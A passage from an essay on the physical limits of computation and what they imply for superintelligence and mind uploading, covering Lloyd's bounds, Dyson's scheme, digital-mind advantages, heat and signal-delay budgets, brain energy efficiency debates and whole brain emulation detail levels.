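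| One kilogram of | Operations per second | Bits of memory | An obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁵ | Heat, and getting data in and out |
| Hot radiation in a litre | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 2.1 × 10³¹ | Containing and controlling it |
| Black hole | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | It evaporates almost at once |

Common estimates of the human brain's computing power range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second. According to Hutter, they come from counting neurons and synapses, from extrapolating simulations of small pieces of brain, and from comparing speech-recognition programs with the part of the brain that handles hearing.

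Dividing Lloyd's number by this one doesn't give the room for improvement, because the two measure different things. Lloyd counts elementary logical operations, which act on a few bits at most. The brain estimates count floating-point operations, which are arithmetic on numbers with many digits and can each take thousands of elementary operations. They also describe what a computer would need to do the brain's work, not how many physical changes occur inside a brain. By Lloyd's way of counting, a kilogram of brain has the same limit as a kilogram of anything else, so an upload would gain only from hardware that uses its matter and energy better than neurons do.

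Still, the gap is so large that the conversion hardly matters. Even if one floating-point operation took a million of Lloyd's operations, which is probably an overestimate, a kilogram of ordinary matter at his limit would have about 10¹⁸ times the computing power of a brain.

### Infinitely many steps in a finite time

Some theorists have looked for machines that would have no such ceiling. The simplest is the Zeno machine, which takes one second over its first step, half a second over the next, a quarter over the next, and so on. After two seconds it has completed infinitely many steps. It could determine whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved no ordinary computer can do in general. A machine that can solve such problems is called a hypercomputer. *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence* (Grabowska and Gunia, 2024) lists other proposals, which rely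 on loops in time, unusual spacetimes or numbers with infinite precision.

A Zeno machine, which completes each step in half the time of the one before, would run out of energy. By Margolus and Levitin's theorem, halving the time for a step doubles the minimum energy it needs, so a one-kilogram machine would run out after about 168 halvings. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, estimate that a civilisation could never gather more than about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules from the expanding universe. Even with all of that energy, the machine would reach only about 336 halvings. Hutter notes that some physical theories, taken in isolation, do allow infinite computation in finite time, but that modern physics as a whole poses severe barriers to it.

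Quantum computers are a more realistic prospect, but they have limits too. Measuring a quantum bit, or qubit, yields only a 0 or a 1, even though its state can correspond to any of the infinitely many points on a sphere. Similarly, it takes 2ⁿ numbers to describe n entangled qubits, but nobody can read most of that information out. Grabowska and Gunia conclude that there is no good evidence that quantum computers can do hypercomputation. The exponential speed-ups of quantum computers apply to particular problems, such as factoring large numbers. The limits on speed and storage already apply to these machines, since Margolus and Levitin's theorem is about quantum systems and Lloyd's laptop is a quantum computer.

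Grabowska and Gunia argue that quantum computers can't lead to superintelligence, partly because they take an intelligence explosion to require hypercomputation. That assumption seems wrong, because as far as anyone knows, humans can't do hypercomputation, so a machine wouldn't need it to outperform them.

### Endless thought on finite energy

A mind that cannot take infinitely many steps in a finite time might still take them in an infinite time, if its energy lasted. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way to do this in 1979. He assumed substrate independence, and that a copy of a mind in a colder body would think more slowly, in proportion to its temperature T. Each thought would produce the same entropy at any temperature but use energy in proportion to T, so the power needed would be proportional to T². If T falls as 1/t, where t is time, the number of thoughts grows without limit,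 like the logarithm of t, while the total energy used stays finite.

This simple version fails because of waste heat. The most power a body can radiate is proportional to T³, so as the body cools, the heat it can lose falls faster than the heat it produces. Dyson proposed hibernation, in which the mind thinks for a shrinking fraction of the time and keeps radiating heat while it sleeps. Suppose the temperature and the waking fraction both fall as t⁻ᵖ. The average rate of thinking then falls as t⁻²ᵖ, which adds up to infinitely many thoughts if p is no more than 1/2. The average power falls as t⁻³ᵖ, which adds up to a finite amount of energy if p is more than 1/3. Both conditions hold for any p between 1/3 and 1/2.

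With p = 3/8, the total number of thoughts grows as the fourth root of time, so it doubles each time the elapsed time increases sixteenfold. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could live forever on about as much energy as the Sun radiates in a few hours.

Dyson assumed that the universe would keep cooling towards absolute zero. In the late 1990s, however, astronomers found evidence that its expansion is accelerating. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, work out the consequences if the cause is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space whose density stays the same as space expands. Every observer would have a horizon beyond which no signal could reach them. The horizon would give off faint radiation at a fixed temperature, about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin for the present rate of expansion. A mind could cool itself below that temperature only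 by spending energy on refrigeration. The energy needed for each thought would therefore stop falling, and a finite supply of energy would allow only a finite number of thoughts.

In their later paper, Krauss and Starkman imagine a shell of self-replicating machines that spreads outwards at nearly the speed of light, converts all the matter it meets into radiation and beams it home. Because the universe is expanding, only 1/64 of the energy now inside the horizon would arrive. If processing each bit used kT ln 2 of energy, with T the temperature of the horizon, this would be enough to process 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* finds that the universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations so far, but the similarity is a coincidence. Krauss and Starkman assume that processing a bit always uses at least kT ln 2, which is too strict for a reversible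 computer. Even a reversible computer, though, would need energy to erase its errors.

They also raise objections that would apply in any expanding universe. A hibernating mind needs an alarm clock, every alarm clock eventually fails, and nobody would be awake to repair it. Each time a finite system radiates away heat from a computation, it drops to a lower energy state, and it can do this only a finite number of times before reaching the lowest.

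Freese and Kinney, in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, agree that Dyson's scheme fails under a cosmological constant, but defend it in other cases. If the energy driving the acceleration slowly thins out, the horizon's temperature also falls, often quickly enough for the scheme to work. They suggest that the growing horizon would also keep making lower energy states available. They call this speculative and are not sure that such a system counts as finite.

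Even if Freese and Kinney are right that Dyson's scheme might let a mind think forever, that mind could not keep becoming more intelligent. They accept that a finite system can store only a finite number of memories for as long as the universe's expansion accelerates, because the material needed to store more has receded beyond the horizon. A mind with finitely many states must eventually return to one it has been in before.

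Dyson saw the problem with memory and proposed analogue storage. The angle between two stars, for example, could in principle record more and more digits as the universe expanded. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) reports that he later appealed to analogue computers to defend his core argument against Krauss and Starkman. But Lloyd holds that analogue computers obey limits similar to those on digital ones, and the Bekenstein bound also applies to analogue devices. *The Beginning and the End* also describes a theory in which a collapsing universe would supply unlimited memory and energy before the crunch. That would require the present expansion to reverse, but that expansion is speeding up.

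### How much the ceilings prove

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) gives six arguments against a runaway growth of machine intelligence, one of which is based on physical limits. He points out that any thinking machine must obey the laws of physics, so it cannot send signals faster than light or predict when a particular atom will decay. He adds that intelligence may also run into limits that arise from its own complexity. He compares these to Dunbar's number, a relation between brain size and group size in primates, which implies that a person can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships.

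Walsh claims that we have no reason to think human intelligence is close to the limit, but little reason to think the limit is far above us either. He does not rule out superintelligence, and he expected machines to surpass humans within 30 or 40 years. He also grants that the physical limits on an electronic or quantum machine are probably much higher than those on a brain.

For computing power, Lloyd's figures give us a reason to think so. Limits that emerge from complexity are harder to assess, because nobody has a theory that predicts where they lie. But Dunbar's number is an odd example for Walsh to choose, because it rises with brain size. If it is a guide to other mental abilities, a mind with more hardware would have a higher limit.

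Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies to Walsh point by point. He accepts that there are limits on speed, communication and energy, citing Bremermann, Bekenstein, Lloyd, Krauss and others, and he thinks that no future kind of hardware will overcome them. But he argues that these limits may be too far away to reach in practice, in which case the growth of machine intelligence would still look like an explosion to us.

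This is a good answer, but Yampolskiy adds some weaker ones. He suggests that the constants of physics may be changing, but a change could lower the limit on computation as easily as raise it. He also suggests that a mind might never reach the edge of a universe whose distant regions separate faster than light, but that expansion puts most of the universe's matter out of reach.

Hutter makes the stronger version of the reply. He argues that today's computers are so far below the physical limits that turning the whole planet into "computronium", the best possible computer per unit of matter, would transform the world enough to reasonably approximate a true singularity. He allows that engineering difficulties could stop the process long before that.

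Chalmers' speed explosion, which fits infinitely many doublings of speed into four years, shows how close the approximation could be. Getting from a brain to Lloyd's limit for ordinary matter takes about 60 doublings, if one again allows a factor of a million for the different kinds of operation. The first 60 doublings take four years minus about a tenth of a nanosecond. Until that moment, nobody could tell from the speed alone whether the process was going to stop or continue to infinity. (In practice, the time needed to build each new machine would slow it down much earlier.)

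The ceilings rule out the fast version of strictly unbounded intelligence, in which a mind passes every finite level before some fixed date. In a finite time, a mind can gather only the matter and energy within reach of its signals, and these support a finite number of states and operations. The slow version also fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, because the mind's memory then stays finite. Krauss and Starkman mention one possible way out, creating new universes and moving information into them, but they regard it as far more speculative than anything else they discuss. Kurzweil proposes the same way out.

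The second reading, that intelligence has no practical ceiling, remains plausible for people planning a few decades ahead, but it is less plausible over centuries of exponential growth. At one doubling every 18 months, the 60 doublings would take 90 years. Krauss and Starkman calculate that no civilisation could sustain Moore's law for more than 600 years, even with everything it could collect from the universe.

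These calculations are consistent with the third reading, that intelligence could go far above ours. They leave room for vastly more computing power, but they don't show how much intelligence the extra power would add. Hutter raises the possibility that humans are already nearly as good at achieving their goals as any agent can be, so that machines with vastly more computing power would be only somewhat more intelligent. He doubts this, but says he cannot rule it out.

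## What a mind gains and pays when biological limits are removed

Even if no mind can be infinitely intelligent, one that no longer ran on a biological brain would escape some severe limits. Bostrom's 2014 book lists ten advantages he expects digital minds to have over biological ones, and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the list. Most of these advantages are hard to dispute individually, but some interfere with each other, and a faithful copy of a human brain would start with only some of them.

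### The advantages of being digital

Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. Bostrom points out that anything a brain does in under a second can take at most about a hundred sequential steps, and perhaps only a few dozen. The brain makes up for this by doing a huge number of things at once, which works well for recognising patterns but badly for calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before.

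An upload would keep only part of this lead. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares estimate that a digital brain would think 10,000 times faster than a human even if each spike (the pulse a neuron sends when it fires) took 1,000 transistor operations in series. The estimate covers only switching speed, and moving data around a machine also takes time. The mind would also need enough hardware to run. Kaj Sotala counts hardware as an advantage only when it exceeds the minimum needed to match a human brain.

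Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, and light travels 2.5 million times faster. Bostrom asks how large a system could be if a signal had to travel between any two of its parts and back within ten milliseconds. A brain would have to fit into 0.11 cubic metres, a ball about 60 centimetres across. An electronic system could fill 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, a ball about 1,050 kilometres across, which is the size of a dwarf planet.

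People can hold only four or five items in working memory. Bostrom suggests that a mind able to hold far more might intuitively grasp relationships that humans have to work out step by step. The gain in long-term storage is less certain because estimates of the brain's capacity vary widely. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, less than a cheap phone. But Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI, estimates in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that the brain's synapses, the connections between its neurons, store about 10¹⁵ bits (125 terabytes), far more than any phone.

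Other advantages come from being a program. Engineers could add neurons to one region of an emulated cortex, or make them fire more readily, and see what happened. Genewein and colleagues write that a digital mind could move to a better computer, perhaps without stopping, and that its operators could pause it, back it up and restore it. Minds of the same design could also directly share what they learn. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of an AI pooling their data every hour, so that each knows everything the others have learned. A group of copies with a common goal, which he calls a "copy clan", would also avoid the conflicts of purpose that slow down human organisations.

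Most of this describes minds that engineers have designed, and a faithful upload would get some of these advantages only if somebody redesigned it.

| | Human brain | Digital mind | Does a faithful upload start with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic steps | Up to 200 a second | Billions a second | Yes, but each neural event takes many steps |
| Signal speed | Up to 120 metres a second | Up to the speed of light | Yes |
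| Copies, backups and pauses | None | As many as the hardware allows | Yes |
| Working memory | Four or five items | Potentially far larger | No |
| Reading | A book in several hours | Several books in seconds | Only by running faster |
| Sharing what it has learned | Teaching and writing | Exchanging data | No |

Bostrom acknowledges that first-generation emulations could not swap memories, because they would not store them in a common format. An upload would also still read line by line. At a thousand times human speed, it would finish a ten-hour book in 36 seconds but experience them as ten hours of reading. It would presumably get tired as well. Its operators could replace it with a rested copy, but they would lose whatever it had learned since they made the copy.

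### Speed and size share one budget

A signal travelling at 120 metres a second crosses a brain 15 centimetres wide in 1.25 milliseconds. Light travels 375 kilometres in that time, so a mind with optical connections could be 375 kilometres wide with no more delay between its farthest parts than between the two sides of a brain. If the same mind ran a million times faster, signals would have to cross it in 1.25 nanoseconds to keep the delay in proportion to its speed of thought. Light travels only 37.5 centimetres in that time, so the mind could be no wider than that.

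For a tightly connected mind, the speed-up multiplied by the width cannot exceed 375 kilometres. Light travels 2.5 million times faster than nerve signals, and a designer can use that advantage to make a mind faster, wider or some of both. Bostrom's list includes processors ten million times faster than neurons and a system the size of a dwarf planet, but no tightly connected mind could have both. At a million times human speed, such a mind could be only two and a half times as wide as a brain, with about 16 times the volume.

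These figures are rough. Only the fastest nerve fibres reach 120 metres a second, and delays in the brain range from a few milliseconds to 100, according to *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a blog post by Anders Sandberg. If a mind can tolerate the equivalent of a 100-millisecond delay, the million-fold version could be 30 metres wide. But signals in wires travel at about half the speed of light, which would halve all the widths.

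Evolution and engineering both seem to have favoured systems whose parts don't spend most of their time waiting for signals. Sandberg divides the time a signal takes to cross a system by the time one of its parts takes to complete a cycle. The ratio is between 0.1 and 10 for a brain and about 0.3 for a microprocessor. Cannell notes that the fastest signals in both travel about ten centimetres per cycle.

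### Planet-sized minds

Futurists call a planet-sized computer a "Jupiter brain" and usually imagine it housing a single mind or a society of software minds. Sandberg's *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999) explains why one enormous mind would have trouble working as a unit. The faster a system runs, the longer its communication delays are relative to each step of its processing. It must therefore be compact, or its parts must work with little long-distance communication.

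Light takes 0.04 seconds to cross a computer with a radius of 6,000 kilometres, slightly smaller than the Earth. If all the parts had to stay in step, the machine could complete only 25 cycles a second, an eighth of the top firing rate of a neuron. If its parts instead ran a million times faster than a human mind, each crossing would seem to take 11 hours, and a reply from the far side would seem to take almost a day.

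Gravity would also limit the size. Sandberg calculates that a solid diamond ball would start to collapse at a radius of about 9,760 kilometres. A structure with half the density could be twice as wide and have four times the mass, but signals would take twice as long to cross it.

He suggests getting around the delays by dividing the machine into small units that are fast internally and exchange results with each other more slowly. Larger groups of units would work on longer timescales, so the outside world might seem to move at a comfortable pace to the system as a whole but seem frozen to each unit. This would work, but the result resembles a civilisation more than a person. Extra hardware can always add more units, but making any one unit larger means making it slower or letting its parts fall out of sync.

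### Getting rid of the heat

A computer produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface, so bigger machines are harder to cool. Sandberg calculates the largest sphere that could cool itself by radiation alone. If each cubic metre produces P watts of heat, a sphere of radius R produces (4/3)πR³P watts. At surface temperature T, it radiates 4πR²σT⁴ watts, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, about 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W m⁻² K⁻⁴. Heat produced equals heat radiated at the maximum radius, R = 3σT⁴/P.

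Ordinary materials melt above about 3,600 K. At that temperature, a ball with the power density of a modern processor, which Sandberg assumes is 100 watts per cubic centimetre, could have a radius of at most 29 centimetres. With the power density of brain tissue, the maximum radius would be two kilometres.

A computer that uses reversible logic can be much larger if it runs more slowly, because it produces less heat. One design that Sandberg considers, based on tiny electronic traps called quantum dots, could have a radius of about 470 metres at full speed. Slowing it to 3 per cent of that speed would cut its heat a thousandfold and allow a radius of 470 kilometres. The larger machine would perform about 30 million times as many operations per second in total, but any single train of thought would run at 3 per cent of the speed.

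Pumping a coolant through the machine removes heat faster than radiation alone, but the pipes take up room. In Sandberg's model, a ball with a radius of one kilometre, made of quantum-dot circuits running at full speed, has less than 1 per cent of its volume left for computing. At 3 per cent of full speed, it has 86 per cent left. The pipes also push the computing parts further apart, so signals take longer to travel between them.

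Cannell estimates that hardware as efficient as a brain would use 10 watts at the brain's speed, with power rising in proportion to speed. Combining his estimate with the 375-kilometre budget gives the following limits for a single, tightly connected mind.

| Speed-up | Time for a signal to cross | Greatest width | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 milliseconds | 375 kilometres | 10 watts |
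| 1,000 | 1.25 microseconds | 375 metres | 10 kilowatts |
| 1,000,000 | 1.25 nanoseconds | 37.5 centimetres | 10 megawatts |

A thousandfold speed-up looks manageable, since the machine would produce about as much heat as a rack of servers and could be as large as a stadium. A millionfold speed-up would mean removing 10 megawatts of heat from a machine the size of a beach ball. If it cooled only by radiation, its surface would reach about 4,500 K and it would melt. Cooling it with water that warmed by 50 degrees as it passed through would take almost 50 litres a second. That is not impossible, but the water channels would take up space in a machine that has none to spare.

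### Is the brain already close to the limit?

The power figures assume hardware as efficient as a brain. If much more efficient hardware were possible, a fast mind would have less heat to shed. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that there is little room for improvement, because the brain already gets nearly as much computation out of each joule as any conventional machine of its kind could.

1. A switch that used only Landauer's minimum energy would be wrong half the time. At room temperature, an unreliable switch needs about 0.1 electronvolts and a reliable one about 1 electronvolt, which is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or roughly 55 times the minimum.
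2. A wire or nerve fibre acts like a chain of tiny devices, each about a nanometre long, and each has to spend that much energy to pass a bit along. The brain's wiring therefore needs between 0.1 and 1 watt.
3. A synapse does about as much work as a device that multiplies two numbers with 8-bit precision. An analogue multiplier of that kind needs about 100,000 charged particles, at roughly 0.1 electronvolts each. For all the brain's synapses together, this comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt.
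4. The brain runs on about 10 watts (half the usual figure), so it is within a factor of ten or so of the minimum.

If Cannell is right, hardware will stop improving soon after it matches the brain. If the brain were instead a million times below the limit, he reckons hardware would keep improving for perhaps two decades after matching it, and an intelligence explosion could bring the same progress in much less time.

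Cannell claims that a superintelligence would not think much faster than an artificial brain running on the same hardware at the same clock rate. He does not claim that a digital mind would be as slow as a human one. He thinks the brain's circuits are slow because slowness saves energy, and that electronic circuits could switch a thousand times faster even at the brain's low voltages.

In a passage that Cannell quotes in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Yudkowsky estimates that the brain is about half a million times less energy-efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows, because neurons have to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre before they can fire again. Cannell replies that if the brain performs 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, each operation uses about 600,000 electronvolts. A millionfold improvement would leave less than one electronvolt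 per operation. That is too little for even one reliable switch, and a synapse has to read a stored value, multiply by it and update it. Cannell's reply is good if the synapse does all this work and the machine is irreversible. He accepts that a fully reversible computer could probably reach such energies, but expects it to be much larger, more fragile or more expensive.

The weakest step in the argument concerns wires. Steven Byrnes, a physicist, argues in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) that moving a bit has no minimum energy. In his account, chips waste energy on their wires because designers use the same voltage for wires and switches. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal in a wire needs only 0.7 millivolts to stand out from the noise. Since the energy rises with the square of the voltage, chips use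 hundreds of thousands of times more energy than the wires require.

Byrnes also argues that a wire is not a chain of separate bits. When the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, the voltage along the whole wire rises together. No segment has to copy a bit from its neighbour, so Landauer's principle does not apply to each segment separately.

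In the comments, Cannell regrets calling his limit "fundamental" and says he meant a trade-off, in which wires can use less energy if they are larger or slower. As evidence, he points out that nerve fibres with an insulating sheath use about as much energy per bit and nanometre as copper wires on chips, though evolution and engineers developed them separately. Byrnes thinks the match between Cannell's formula and real chips is a coincidence, and his explanation of the chips' energy use seems better because it follows from ordinary circuit theory. But he doubts that manufacturers will reduce that energy use soon. The methods he describes include tiny voltage converters at every transistor and switches with moving parts, and nobody has made them work at scale. Cannell's estimate may therefore be a fair guide to the next generations of chips even though it is not a law of physics.

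Even if all the estimates are right, the argument has another gap. The estimates cover the energy needed to do what synapses do, but a different method might reach the same answer with far fewer operations. Arithmetic is the clearest example. According to figures quoted in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, a chip uses about 20 femtojoules to add two 32-bit numbers and about 1.3 nanojoules to fetch them from memory. A person who takes ten seconds to do the same sum uses about 100 joules of brain energy, tens of billions of times more. Cannell accepts that brains are probably inefficient at tasks like multiplying large numbers, and limits his claim to tasks that mattered in evolution, such as vision. His estimate therefore applies best to an upload that copies the brain synapse by synapse, and less well to a redesigned mind.

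Yudkowsky thinks redesign could greatly reduce the number of operations a mind needs, because a designer could use a billion sequential operations per second, while a brain manages about a hundred. Cannell replies that a purely serial processor leaves almost all of its transistors idle, and that the networks behind recent AI are highly parallel. This shows that serial computing wastes hardware, but not that every problem can be split into parallel parts. The brain's limit of about a hundred steps per second is a handicap on problems that can't be split.

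The energy used in fetching data matters for uploads too. Cannell calculates that a graphics processor has enough computing power to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but less than a thousandth of the memory needed. Holding one brain would take about 1,000 processors, which could then run about 1,000 copies of it at once. Since fetching a stored value takes much more energy than using it, fetching each value once and using it for many copies saves energy. Running one copy a thousand times faster would mean fetching everything a thousand times as often. Genewein and colleagues warn that as AI models grow, moving data between memory and processors can become the main limit on their speed. With hardware like today's, it would therefore be easier to run many copies of an uploaded mind than to make one copy faster.

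How much Cannell's argument matters depends on whether energy is scarce. Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as an efficiency, the useful work a system does per unit of information it irreversibly processes. By that definition, running a mind faster at the same efficiency does not make it more intelligent. But a computer can draw thousands of times more power from the grid than a brain can get from food, and someone who wants an answer by tomorrow may be willing to pay for the electricity.

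### Could narrow channels be useful?

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argues that one of our biological limits, slow communication, is good for us. As Genewein and colleagues report it, people process information internally much faster than they can take it in or give it out. Because we cannot tell each other everything, we have to build deep models of the world and of other people, and compress what we know into abstractions. Lawrence calls the ratio of internal processing to communication the "embodiment factor". It is high for humans and low for machines, so a machine may never need abstractions like ours and may not learn to form them.

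By Cannell's figures, a brain that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second and takes in five words a second, at about ten bits each, performs two trillion operations for every bit of language. A large language model can read several books in seconds, but it does far less processing per word.

Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human text seems to give models at least some grasp of human abstractions, since the text is full of them, but they are not sure this is enough. One of them, Alexander Lerchner, has proposed an "abstraction barrier", by which AI systems trained mainly on human ideas may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. The report illustrates this with a hypothetical modern model trained on as much text as today's, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. It seems very unlikely that such a model would arrive at general relativity. The comparison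 is a little unfair to the model, though, because getting there from the same starting point took many people more than two centuries and required new experiments. The report also cites a proof, produced with AI, that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. Results like this show that AI can go well beyond its training text, though a proof can be original without introducing a new concept.

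An upload would have an advantage over these models because it would start with human abstractions and the machinery that formed them. Running it faster would not in itself endanger either. If it thought a thousand times faster but still communicated with the outside world at the old rate, its embodiment factor would be a thousand times higher. Lawrence's worry applies more to direct sharing of memories, because copies that could exchange whole experiences would have less reason to work out what those experiences had in common. If this made them worse at abstract thought, their operators could restrict them to ordinary language, whereas people cannot widen the channels between their own brains.

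## How much of the brain's physics an upload must copy

Cannell's energy estimate is for the work that synapses do, but nobody knows whether that is the right level of detail for an upload to copy. An upload that needed less detail would take less energy to run. One that had to track individual molecules might use so much energy that it lost every advantage over the brain. A critic who assumes that molecular detail is necessary could argue that uploads will never be much more intelligent than we are.

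### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, distinguish emulating a system from simulating it. They describe a system by its internal state x, a rule f that turns the present state and the inputs I into the next state, and a function g that turns the state into outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

One system simulates another if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the other if, in addition, the states of the two systems can be matched one-to-one and change according to the same rule.

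No model of a brain could meet this definition strictly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny initial differences grow into large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard in which the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise. The upload would then act in ways the original might have, but its actions wouldn't always match the original's.

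The definition doesn't specify what x should include, which could be anything from the average activity of each brain region to the position of every molecule. Sandberg and Bostrom adapt a list of eleven levels of detail from John Fiala, who took part in the workshop behind their roadmap, and estimate what it would take to run a human brain in real time at most of these levels. The last column below uses their figures to show how long a computer performing 10¹⁸ operations per second, roughly the speed of a top supercomputer, would need to simulate one second of brain activity.

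| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory in terabytes | Time per second of brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 1 millisecond |
| 4 | Firing of single neurons, state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 1 second |
| 5 | Voltages, ion channels and ions in small compartments of each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 | 3 hours |
| 6 | Also neurotransmitters and products of metabolism | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ | 4 months |
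| 7 | Also proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ | 3 years |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ | 30 years |
| 9 | Also where the complexes are in the cell | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ | 30,000 years |
| 10 | Every molecule | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁷ years |

(Levels 1 and 2 describe whole modules and regions of the brain, and level 11 is quantum mechanics. The roadmap gives no processing estimate for these.)

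Each estimate is the product of a few assumed numbers. At level 6, for example, Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10¹⁶ compartments with 100 substances in each. They assume each quantity is updated 10,000 times a second and each update takes 1,000 operations, which gives 10²⁵ operations per second. The results are very rough. For level 4, the factors they list multiply to 10¹⁹, not the 10¹⁸ they give.

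Whole brain emulation relies on an assumption called scale separation, which means that the behavior of the larger and slower parts of a system doesn't depend on the details of the smaller and faster ones. Lasers have this property, so physicists can predict how their light grows and decays without following each atom. Turbulent fluids lack it, so predicting them requires simulating the small eddies too. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that if the brain has no such separation at any workable scale, whole brain emulation is infeasible. They also mention experimental evidence that stimulating one neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, which suggests that single neurons can matter but doesn't show that single molecules do.

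An informal poll at the 2007 Oxford workshop found a rough consensus that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two participants were more optimistic. Two others thought that the first emulations might need some elements of levels 8 and 9, but that later ones could mostly run at level 4 or 5 once researchers had learned what they could leave out.

Level 6 requires ten million times as much computing power as level 4. In the roadmap's forecasts, a million-dollar computer reaches level 4 in 2019 or 2042, depending on which price trend continues, and level 6 in 2044 or 2087. So if the workshop participants were right, having to copy more detail could delay uploads by decades, but it would not remove their potential advantages.

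Level 10, by contrast, means simulating the brain molecule by molecule, which would take at least a thousand times Lloyd's limit for a kilogram of ordinary matter. Even a perfect computer would have to weigh a tonne or more to match the speed of a 1.4-kilogram brain, so such an upload would be slower than the brain, bigger or both. Critics therefore have to show that an upload needs detail close to level 10 if they want to rule out fast uploads.

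### The case for molecules

The physicist Richard Jones tries to show this in *Your mind will not be uploaded*. His argument has four steps.

1. Living things process information with molecules. Ion channels are proteins that open or close by changing shape when the voltage changes. Receptors change shape when a neurotransmitter binds to them, and chains of similar changes strengthen or weaken synapses. A single protein can even work as a logic gate, active only when the right chemicals are attached.
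2. A model of neurons and synapses replaces all this with equations. Their parameters differ from one synapse to the next and change as the brain processes information, and nobody can measure them in a living brain.
3. Engineers can ignore the individual electrons in a phone's processor because they designed its circuits to respond in the same way to many slightly different physical states. Nobody designed the brain, so there is no reason to expect a clean digital layer in it.
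4. A true simulation would therefore have to work at the scale of molecules, which is beyond any foreseeable computer.

Jones is confident that nobody alive today will be uploaded, but less sure that uploading is impossible in principle. In an article for The Conversation, he writes that emulation would be possible only if we could separate the brain's logical operations from the molecular detail.

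The first step seems right, but the fourth doesn't follow from it. A gas also consists of molecules, and engineers predict its pressure without following any of them. Similarly, each ion channel in a nerve opens and closes at random, but a stretch of nerve fibre has so many that their combined current is fairly smooth. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which Jones mentions, describe how a nerve impulse travels without referring to any individual channel.

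Natural selection would also have favored some scale separation. Heat constantly jostles the molecules in a cell, so a neuron whose output depended on the exact position of each one would be useless. Jones stresses that this randomness is built into the way cells process information. But if so, a brain restarted from the same state could not repeat its own molecular history, and an upload would only have to get the probabilities right. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that some structures, such as the tiny spines that carry synapses, contain so few copies of certain proteins that one chance event can flip a chemical switch. A model of those structures would need random events, but it could draw them from the right distribution without calculating the path of every water molecule.

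Jones also suggests, more speculatively, that the randomness comes from quantum fluctuations, and that these might make a person's decisions unpredictable in principle. Even if they do, this would only prevent an upload from predicting what its original will do next, and the upload could still be just as good at mathematics.

The second step is much harder. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) says that electron microscopes, which produced nearly all existing wiring maps, reveal the shapes of neurons but very little about their chemistry. For instance, the images do not show which receptors a synapse has, and these affect its strength.

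Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who attended the Oxford workshop, has proposed finding the missing parameters by system identification, an engineering method that treats a small part of a system as a box, records its inputs and outputs, and fits a model that reproduces the relationship between them. The model can ignore anything inside the box that doesn't affect the output. That answers Jones in principle, but it needs a huge number of recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron, single-spike resolution. They expect recording a whole mammalian brain this way to remain extremely challenging. They propose learning how function follows from structure in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying what they learn to larger brains.

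How much of the brain's physics an upload must copy depends on what the upload is for. Jones sets a demanding standard: the simulation must predict a particular person's behaviour and convince others that it is that person. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish this from a "species generic" emulation, which shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn as well as a human, but does not reproduce any particular person. A generic emulation would be enough if the goal is superintelligence. It might use typical values for each type of synapse and acquire its knowledge by learning, so it would require far fewer measurements of any one brain.

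Jones's third step may even favour other kinds of machine intelligence. If evolution left the brain with no clean layers, a designed system that has them could do similar work with much less computation. His argument suggests that copying a brain would take a lot of computation, but it sets no limit on machines that aren't copies.

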